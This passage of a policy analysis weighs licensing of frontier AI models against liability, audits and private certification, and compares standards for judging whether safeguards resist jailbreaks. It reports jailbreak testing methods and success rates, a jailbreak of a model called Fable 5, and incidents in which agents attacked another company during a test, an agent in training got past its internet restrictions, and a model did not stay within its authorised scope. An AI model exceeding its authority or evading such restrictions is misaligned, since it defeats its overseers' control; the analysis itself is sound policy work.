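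The principle favours a public authority only if that authority is answerable to the public. After the June order, Transformer could not tell whether officials wanted safety or to hurt a company they disliked. ControlAI would give the power to a panel of commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with staggered terms and a roughly even split between the two main parties.

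Anthropic offers several possible limits on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for any remedy, require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The last limit would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. It would also return much of the decision to the private sector, because the evaluators may be private organisations.

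### Why liability may not be enough

A legislature could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. A firm that expected to pay in full would have good reason to buy every safeguard worth its cost. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four things that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

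For AI, differences in knowledge and running costs probably favour liability over licensing. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and courts need to act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator also has to examine models that never cause harm. But the government may know things that developers don't, such as which hostile groups are trying to obtain a model and how capable those groups are.

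Regulation is favoured here because victims may be unable to sue and firms may be unable to pay for all the harm. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn who attacked them, let alone which model the attacker used. A firm also cannot pay out more than it has, so it may ignore the risk of damages beyond its assets. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed these last two problems mathematically. Society is best off when a firm chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises

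x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm it would do. A firm that faces only liability will minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue, y is the value of the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm h and the assets y. If q is less than 1, or the assets are worth less than the harm, the firm spends too little on care.

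An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A firm with $10bn in assets offers a model that could cause $100bn of harm. A safeguard costing $300m would cut the probability of that harm from 1% to 0.2%, and victims would certainly sue if it occurred. Each expected amount below is the probability of harm multiplied by the sum at stake.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Reduction |
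|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the accident | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points |
| Expected harm to society | $1bn | $200m | $800m |
| Firm's expected liability | $100m | $20m | $80m |

Society would gain $800m from a safeguard that costs $300m, but the firm would save only $80m in expected liability, so it does not buy the safeguard. If the victims had only an even chance of suing, the firm would save $40m.

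With these numbers, a firm certain to face a lawsuit would buy the safeguard once it had more than $37.5bn in assets, even though it still couldn't pay for all the damage. Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion is far above that, but a valuation depends on expected profits, and a catastrophe could destroy those before any victim collected. The argument is stronger for smaller developers, because liability restrains them least, but Anthropic's framework would exempt many of them. It covers only companies with more than $500m a year in AI revenue or more than $1bn a year in AI research spending, which spares newcomers the cost of compliance.

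How well lawsuits deter harm also depends on the liability rule. Shavell explains that courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A developer that met this standard would owe nothing for any harm its model still caused, so the threat of a lawsuit would not discourage it from offering the model more widely.

Besides regulation, Shavell's remedies for firms that cannot pay include criminal penalties and a minimum level of assets for anyone carrying on a dangerous activity. Compulsory insurance would work similarly. If the firm in the example had to insure against the full $100bn, and the insurer could check its safeguards, a fair premium would fall from $1bn to $200m once the firm installed the new safeguard, so the firm would buy it. But the insurer would need the same skill in judging safeguards as a licensing authority,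 and enough money to pay $100bn after one accident.

Shavell concludes that liability and regulation usually work best together. In one numerical example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability alone did better than a safety standard alone when firms had $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued. When they had $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the standard did better, and adding liability brought no benefit. An AI developer that could pay for only a tenth of the harm it caused would be well into the range where regulation matters most, unless the regulator set the standard badly. Shavell's regulator knows only the average danger, so its standard is too strict for safe firms and too lax for risky ones.

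His model supports a binding safety standard, but a government could also enforce one through inspections and fines. The case for approving each AI system before release still depends on the risk of harm that nobody can undo.

### The penalty for caution

A developer that delays a model to improve its safeguards may lose customers to rivals that don't. Supporters argue that a licence requiring every developer to pass the same test before release would help careful companies, because rivals could no longer gain an advantage by skipping it.

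Anthropic provided the clearest evidence for this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous abilities. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company's lead has no bearing on how dangerous its model is. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep, and that competition was part of what made this one hard to keep.

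ARI claims more broadly that in the past two years OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule prevented this. ARI gives no details, so the claim adds little to the Anthropic case.

OpenAI's conduct in the following months is evidence to the contrary. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which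 it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that a developer will sometimes give up training time and a finished product without a legal order. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model, whereas it paused training only after something had gone wrong. In each case OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and decided when it would be safe to continue, and no outsider could have required it to stop. OpenAI had also seen the government shut down a competitor's models in June, so its caution may have come partly from fear of regulation.

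A supporter of licensing can accept that OpenAI behaved well. But the public needs every developer with a dangerous model to be careful, and one company's pause does not restrain the others. A common rule would restrain them, at least where the law can reach them.

### Medicines, aircraft and pathogens

Governments already require permission for many dangerous activities, and supporters of licensing often cite these rules as proof that it can work. Anderljung and colleagues draw most on medicines, aircraft and dangerous pathogens, but they also mention power stations and banks.

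| Field | What needs permission | What a regulator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Selling a drug | Trial results, and a product that stays the same after the trial |
| Aircraft | Putting a design into service, with a separate certificate for experimental flights | The design, the parts and the test flights |
| Dangerous pathogens | In most cases, possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | The people with access, the security and the laboratory |

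Medicines are the best-known example of products tested before sale. A drug has a fixed composition, so a trial on some patients helps predict its effect on others. But developers alter the safeguards on an AI model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and each change may make earlier test results less reliable. Attackers also try to make the safeguards fail, while patients have no motive to make a drug fail. A drug company seeks approval for particular conditions, but there is no complete list of uses to test for a general-purpose model. ControlAI's application licence would partly solve this problem by making businesses declare what they will use a model for.

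Speed is another difference. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the US or European system. He thinks this is already too slow for medicines that AI helps to discover. A review that long would make no sense for AI models, because newer ones replace them within months.

Aviation is a closer comparison in some respects. A regulator can ground an aircraft after an accident, as it could suspend a hosted model. The separate certificate for experimental aircraft is also a precedent for licensing AI before release, because it lets the manufacturer test a dangerous machine under restrictions. But engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break and require a safety margin, and nobody can yet do the same for a language model. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities existed,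 and Anthropic still describes such testing as a young discipline.

The pathogen rules resemble AI licensing most closely where a few known people hold something dangerous. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain organisms and toxins must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. A government could treat the holders of Mythos 5 or another reduced-safeguard version in much the same way. It could check who has access, how they protect the model and what they use it for, without first deciding whether the model is safe in general.

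The comparison with laboratory pathogens fails on theft and public use. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector taking inventory will find nothing missing. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI models remotely, whereas laboratories do not offer the public remote use of pathogens.

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible for a developer's procedures, such as its security, records and control over who uses which version. An inspector can confirm that a company ran its tests and kept to its access list. It is much harder to establish whether a public model's safeguards will withstand the next attack, and a licence for a product like Fable 5 would depend on the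 answer.

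## What is the case against strict licensing?

A licensing authority that cannot measure safeguards precisely has to rely on judgement, and most objections to licensing concern who would exercise that judgement and under what pressure. Some objectors expect AI to become very powerful. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he still prefers layered technical defences and private oversight to heavy regulation that could lock in poor results. Ball is not a neutral observer, since he advised the White House during 2025 and, as River Page reported in The Free Press, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI.

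### Political abuse

An official who controls a licence can hurt a company by leaving its application unanswered, whereas fining the company would require the official to act and give reasons. A frontier developer loses sales and part of its lead with each week of delay.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says an administration with power over model releases could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. Because the framework of August 2026 is secret, the public might never find out.

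Conner presents these only as possibilities. The evidence of hostility concerns Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting since February, including in court, over its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and wrote that each new day vindicated the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic, according to Lawfare. His remark does not show that the Commerce Department acted out of spite. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

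The criticism also comes from people who have worked with this administration. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compares the June order to a sudden ban on a medicine, imposed after a few patients go to hospital, by a government that has never regulated medicines before. In this analogy, nobody can tell whether the government wants a remedy for that side effect, a remedy for all side effects, or an apology. Ball also complained that he had no text to analyse or policy to criticise.

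Supporters of licensing can reply that all this happened without a licensing law. Officials already had enough power to shut down two models, and they will keep it if Congress does nothing. Conner asks Congress for a frontier AI law, which he thinks may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. He would require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever legal authority the president used. A deadline would also help if applications succeeded automatically unless the licensing authority refused them with reasons by then.

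Court review offers less protection than it seems to, because a ruling can come too late. The June controls ended before a judge could rule on them. An official who wants to delay a launch until after an election may not mind losing the case later.

### Capture by large companies

Regulators often come to serve the firms they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this can happen without bribery, because officials deal with the same companies for years, know less than the companies do, and so defer to them. AI is especially prone to this because so many of the experts work for the developers. Compliance also has fixed costs, such as testing, security and lawyers, which are a far greater burden for a small firm than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei says Anthropic also intends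 to spend substantial money supporting its own policy proposals.

Ball concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other groups whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies. A single regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure. They might ask for a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with professional work, and Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill with such a provision. He thinks these conflicts belong in a legislature, where politicians have to take responsibility for the choice.

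The best reply is to keep the licence narrow. An authority that may consider only biological weapons and major cyberattacks has no power to protect lawyers from competition. A high spending threshold, like Anthropic's, would exempt most small firms. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as they think China and European states do. Europe is a debatable example because it has few frontier developers.

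Exempting developers that spend below a threshold does not prevent established companies from shaping the licensing tests in their own favour. A newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually spend enough to need a licence, and it will then face tests that its rivals helped to design.

### Costs to researchers and defenders

Repairing software takes much the same skills as attacking it, so a licence that keeps a model from criminals will also keep it from some defenders. For two weeks, the June order cut off Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released specifically to defenders, while attackers who used other models kept their access.

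Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if dangerous abilities spread widely, society would have to strengthen its critical infrastructure. It would probably need to deploy frontier models broadly to do this, because those models are likely to be the best at defence. A regulator may not give this benefit enough weight, because everyone can see when a model it approved is misused, but nobody can count the break-ins that a withheld model would have prevented.

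Licensing could also discourage research on safeguards. A researcher who tests a jailbreak is deliberately causing the event that the law is meant to prevent. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties in their models if finding them brought the models under regulation. If developers stopped looking, the public would learn much less about these risks, because it still depends on developers for most of what it knows about them.

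A legislature could address much of this criticism with exceptions. The Commerce Department's early exemption for some users of Mythos 5 shows that officials can treat defenders separately. A law could also protect researchers who report jailbreaks responsibly, and could require every large developer to run the same tests, so that not running them would itself be a breach.

Lists of approved users favour institutions that officials already know. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software, or an independent researcher without an employer, would struggle to get on one. An authority could create a quick approval process for individuals, but every extra user adds another account that an attacker might steal.

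### Whether licensing is feasible

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the cost of building a capable model keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly intrusive enforcement to restrict such models to licensed developers. They also thought licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society more exposed to a failure at any of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued more generally for making society resilient to misuse rather than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

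Ball's estimate of how quickly costs fall supports the case against strict licensing. He expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. On that trend, a capability that costs $100m to produce now would cost about $1m in two years, and far more people could afford it.

Another problem is deciding which models should need a licence. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by spending longer on each question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They add that nobody has settled what counts as training. It might include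 the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart.

US agencies also make rules so slowly that developers could release several models before a rule is finished. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the usual stages for a significant rule. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final text. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies, it needs a separate approval. The paper lists steps that take 208 days before that request reaches the budget office, which then has another 60 days to review it.

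A licensing system may also be underfunded. Ball points out that BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the June order, had outdated computer systems and too little funding to enforce its controls on AI chips, even though those controls had bipartisan support.

Supporters can answer that a licence only needs to work for a while. If defenders get a new model first, they can repair their systems before the public, including criminals, can use anything similar. Licensing would then allow time to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. It would work best where few companies are at the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten in the United States. Ball favours concentrating on these firms, partly because the government can keep track of them without greatly expanding its own capacity. How much time a licence provides depends on how soon foreign or open-weight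 models catch up.

Congress could speed up rulemaking by exempting an AI regulator from these procedures, as Mark and Scher recommend. But public comment forces officials to disclose a proposed rule and answer criticism of it. The June order skipped that stage, and an exemption would make it easier for officials to skip it again.

### What the courts have decided about speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Licensing may conflict with it because the developer's code or the model's answers might be speech. Mark and Scher review the case law in detail, but they consider government approval of AI models a sound policy, which gives them some motive to be optimistic about its chances in court.

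A prior restraint is a government order that forbids a communication before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study by the Defense Department. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. One of the few successful attempts came in 1979, when a district judge blocked a magazine article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

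Licensing is a milder form, which Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Courts have accepted it where the scheme has four safeguards against censorship:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The scheme doesn't need these if it ignores what people say and regulates only the time, place or manner of saying it.

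Two cases about encryption come closest to the question of AI code. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein argued that this requirement stopped him from publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, or discussing it at conferences. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was speech. The case reached an appeals court in 1999, but Mark and Scher report that the judges did not extend protection to object code, the form that a computer runs. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court never considered it.

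In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that a judge weighing the government's interest should consider what the code can do, especially if it is encryption code. Both cases were about export licences, which the Commerce Department also used against Anthropic.

Later courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. Cases on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act are particularly relevant to bypasses because the law restricts tools that get around the digital locks on films, music and other works. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington acknowledged that this might make it harder to express some things in code, but found that the law did not target expression. Congress could try to describe a ban on jailbreaking software in the same way.

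### What the courts might decide about AI

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, or on the output of language models, so any claim that goes beyond these cases is a prediction. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, because people don't communicate through trillions of numbers. They think a model's answers will probably count as the user's speech, and note that the Supreme Court has also recognised a right to hear speech. They doubt that courts will treat the model as a speaker in its own right.

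The prediction about weights is plausible for a company that keeps its weights secret. It is less plausible for open-weight models, because scientists study published weights and a developer could argue that publishing them is part of scientific exchange.

If a court found that a licence restricted speech, the outcome would depend on what the authority tested. A rule about securing weights against theft doesn't depend on what anyone says, so the government would only have to show that the rule had a substantial connection to an important interest. If the rule instead concerned whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon, it would depend on the content of the text, and the government would have to show that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher are encouraged by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban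 on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

Developers train models to refuse many lawful requests, such as those for crude jokes or sexual stories. If a licence required every safeguard to resist every jailbreak, the government would be enforcing a private company's limits on lawful speech, and a court could easily find that too broad. Drafters therefore have a strong reason to name the dangers they are concerned about.

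An agency would take a legal risk by creating a licence on its own. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise such a question.

### What due process would require

The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. To decide what procedure is fair, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much further safeguards would help, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. This protection applies only if the person has a legitimate claim to the property, rather than just a hope of getting it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university declined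 to renew it.

A company that already holds a licence has a much better claim than a first-time applicant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. By analogy, a developer whose licensed model already serves customers could probably insist on notice and a hearing before its licence was withdrawn. Mark and Scher suggest that licences should expire unless renewed, so that no holder gains a permanent claim.

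The right to a prior hearing has an exception for emergencies. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food first and hear the owner later. Mark and Scher predict that courts would treat an imminently dangerous model the same way, which seems right. But a law would have to say who decides that there is an emergency and how soon the hearing must follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its June order. According to Anthropic, the order cited "national security authorities". If those words were enough to establish an emergency, the right to a prior hearing would offer little protection.

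### What critics would do instead

Critics of licensing mostly accept that frontier AI needs some oversight. The alternatives they propose differ in which kinds of bypass they cover and whether they could stop a dangerous release.

| Alternative | Developer supplies fewer safeguards | User defeats safeguards | System exceeds its authority | Could it stop a release in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
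| Company-level rules | Yes | Only through the developer's defences and monitoring | Yes, including during internal use | Only with a power to refuse permission |
| Approved private regulators | If the developer opts in | If the developer opts in, through its defences | If the developer opts in | No, the developer could release without a certificate |
| Mandatory audits | Yes | Only by testing the developer's defences | If auditors can examine internal use | Only if a failed audit blocks release |
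| Incident reporting | After an incident | After someone discovers it | After an incident | No, but a report could delay the next release |
| Liability | After harm | After harm, if the law holds the developer responsible | After harm | No, except by deterrence |

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example any developer that spends more than $1bn a year on advanced AI research. They compare AI companies to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A drug rarely changes after it leaves the factory. Company-level rules would also avoid disputes about when an update becomes a new model, and could cover dangers that no single model presents. A developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. A regulator that examined them separately might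 approve both, although they could be dangerous together.

A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and bankruptcy. Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to say what should happen when companies below the threshold gain dangerous abilities, and admit that they have no very good solution. They also leave open what the rules would require, which could range from disclosure to operating licences like those for nuclear plants. This alternative therefore replaces licences for individual models but could still include a licence for the company.

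Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks competing bodies would adopt new technology faster than a government agency, and that companies would trust them more with commercial secrets.

The obvious danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball recognises this and proposes safeguards, with the government overseeing the private certifiers. But a reckless developer could still stay outside the scheme, and losing protection from lawsuits would not deter a company that could not afford to pay damages anyway.

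A compulsory audit applies to careless developers as well as careful ones. If failing it blocks release, the audit works much like a licence and raises most of the same objections, although a president may find a private auditor harder to control. Requiring incident reports demands less of developers. Officials and other developers would have learned about Amazon's jailbreak without anything being shut down, and over time the reports would show which safeguards fail most often. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want developers to report regularly on dangerous new abilities and disclose major decisions between reports. Reporting rules could warn the government of a dangerous release, but officials would need some other power to prevent it.

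Critics of strict licensing disagree most about liability as an alternative. Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, but not if a customer misuses the model, just as victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because a jailbroken model, unlike a phone line, can supply skill that an attacker lacks. Ball's practical objections are stronger. He reports that only about half the money from injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccines. Most cases also end in dismissal or settlement, so they give developers little guidance on how careful to be.

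### Which objections could better drafting answer?

A legislature could meet many of the objections through the way it designs the licence. Published standards, deadlines, reasons for refusal and access to a court would satisfy most of what the First Amendment seems to require, and would also make political favouritism harder to hide. Hearings and fixed terms would address the due process objections. A spending threshold would protect small firms, and restricting the licence to a short list of dangers would limit both lobbying and interference with lawful speech. But detailed public standards could help attackers work out what the authority doesn't test. And if applications succeed automatically at the deadline, an underfunded authority could let a dangerous model through because it fell behind.

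Other objections apply to any licence that requires permission before release. The government must be able to refuse permission, and an appeal cannot restore the weeks a developer has lost. The licensing authority will usually know less about a model than the company that built it. It will sometimes keep useful tools from defenders, and it cannot control models outside its reach. These are good reasons to require licences only for the few systems whose release could cause severe and irreversible harm. They would be reasons to reject licensing altogether if the authority could not tell dangerous systems from safe ones often enough to justify the delay.

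## How could a regulator test whether safeguards are strong enough?

A regulator could require that no bypass exists, that finding one takes more than a set amount of effort, that a bypass adds little to what attackers can get elsewhere, or that the model is safe even with its safeguards off. One of these standards would ban every frontier model available in December 2026, and another would permit most of them.

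### Requiring that no bypass exists

This standard is the easiest to write into a law, but no current frontier model is likely to meet it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none kept its ordinary safety rating under jailbreak attack. Newer models do better, but some attacks still succeed. The security company Gray Swan tests models with attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

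Even a perfect test score wouldn't prove that no bypass exists, because testers learn only about the attacks they try. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) list 67 basic techniques that combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, and they ran 1,500 of them. A regulator that required such proof before granting a license would in effect ban frontier models.

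### Setting a minimum effort

FAR.AI estimates the price of finding a universal jailbreak by multiplying the expected number of attempts by the cost of each. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, of which 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (about one in 16) and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro (about one in 56). None were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could only estimate a minimum price for those two models.

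If n random attempts to bypass a model's safeguards all fail, a tester can be 95% confident, by a statistical rule of thumb, that the true success rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 failures that limit is 0.3%, so an attacker who picked from the same pool of attempts would need at least 333 on average. The tester therefore has to make about three times as many attempts as the test can show an attacker would need. To certify that finding a jailbreak this way costs at least $1m, a regulator would have to spend about $3m on each model.

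The cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on who is attacking. When experts rather than a random process assembled the attacks, 385 out of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, though these are often more powerful. AISI (2026) has published an automated method of this kind, which it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. Once someone posts a working technique online, other attackers can get it for almost nothing.

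A minimum effort is still useful as a floor. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires models to resist common attacks that other developers already defend against, so a developer that failed it could hardly claim that the regulator's demand was impossible to meet. But a good result is "a floor, not a clean bill of health", according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### Comparing a bypass with other tools

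A jailbreak matters less if attackers can get the same help from a search engine or another model. A regulator could therefore compare what an attacker can do with and without the jailbroken model. Under this standard, a model with no unusual abilities would pass however weak its safeguards were, because a jailbreak can't unlock abilities the model doesn't have. The standard would be most demanding for the developer with the most capable model.

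The regulator would have to choose a baseline for the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers belong to, still treated that choice as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). If the baseline includes other companies' jailbroken models, every developer whose model is no more capable than Grok 4.5 could point out that FAR.AI broke Grok's cyber safeguards for $24, and the most careless company would in effect set the standard for the others. If the baseline excludes jailbroken models, the regulator will sometimes block help that criminals can easily get elsewhere.

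The baseline also changes as open-weight models improve. In cybersecurity, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A jailbreak that was serious in January might therefore be acceptable by the summer, even if the model and its safeguards have not changed.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A regulator could measure what a model can do without safeguards, rather than test whether jailbreaks work. A model that lacked dangerous abilities would stay safe even if a user defeated its safeguards, a thief stole its weights, or its developer published them. In 2024, AISI published a template that developers can use to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

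The most capable models would now fail such a test. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run with their safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

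The simulation made the attack easier than many real ones. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

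When safeguards pass a test, the result is hard to interpret because the model may have failed the task only for lack of time. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so a regulator that stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures.

| Standard | What it would permit today | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass exists | Probably no frontier model | Testing cannot prove it |
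| A bypass costs more than a set effort | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a limit of $10,000 on FAR.AI's method, but not Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | The price depends on the attacker's skill and method |
| A bypass adds little to other tools | Most models behind the leaders, and a leading model whose known jailbreaks are minor | The baseline moves, and careless developers lower it |
| The model is safe with safeguards off | Older and weaker models, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra | It excludes many of the most useful models |

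A licensing law could use three of these standards for separate decisions. The regulator would test a model with its safeguards off to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need a licence, set a minimum effort for bypassing the safeguards to decide whether the public may use it, and compare it with other tools to decide how urgently the developer must fix a jailbreak found later. Requiring that no bypass exists would only give the regulator a reason to refuse every applicant.

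### Applying the standards to the June jailbreak

Fable 5 failed the no-bypass standard in June because Amazon's researchers had bypassed its safeguards. It would also have failed a test with its safeguards off, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and almost any human expert.

The result on effort is unclear because nobody has published how much work it took to find Amazon's technique. The researchers found it less than two days after the release, which suggests it took little effort, but it unlocked only a narrow behaviour. FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, so it would not have counted this one. It also tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so its good result doesn't apply to the version Amazon attacked.

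Anthropic argues, in effect, that the jailbreak added little. In its own tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, what Amazon obtained was of little use to an attacker, but they don't quite show that the technique was harmless. Anthropic compared the models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and weaker models may do as well as stronger ones on easy flaws but worse on hard ones. A regulator would want to test the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic has not described such a test.

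Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Katie Moussouris, the expert who judged the researchers' requests to be ordinary defensive work, said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article that Willison (2026) quotes on his technology blog. But she is not reported to have repeated the comparison with other models, and no independent tester appears to have published a replication.

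Anthropic is also the only source for the claim that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and for CAISI's favourable verdict on the safeguards. The 99% figure doesn't cover variations of the technique that an attacker might try next. Anthropic doesn't say how many extra false alarms the classifier raises, so outsiders can't weigh them against the improvement.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

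In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had discussed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from informational (0) to critical (4), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

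- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

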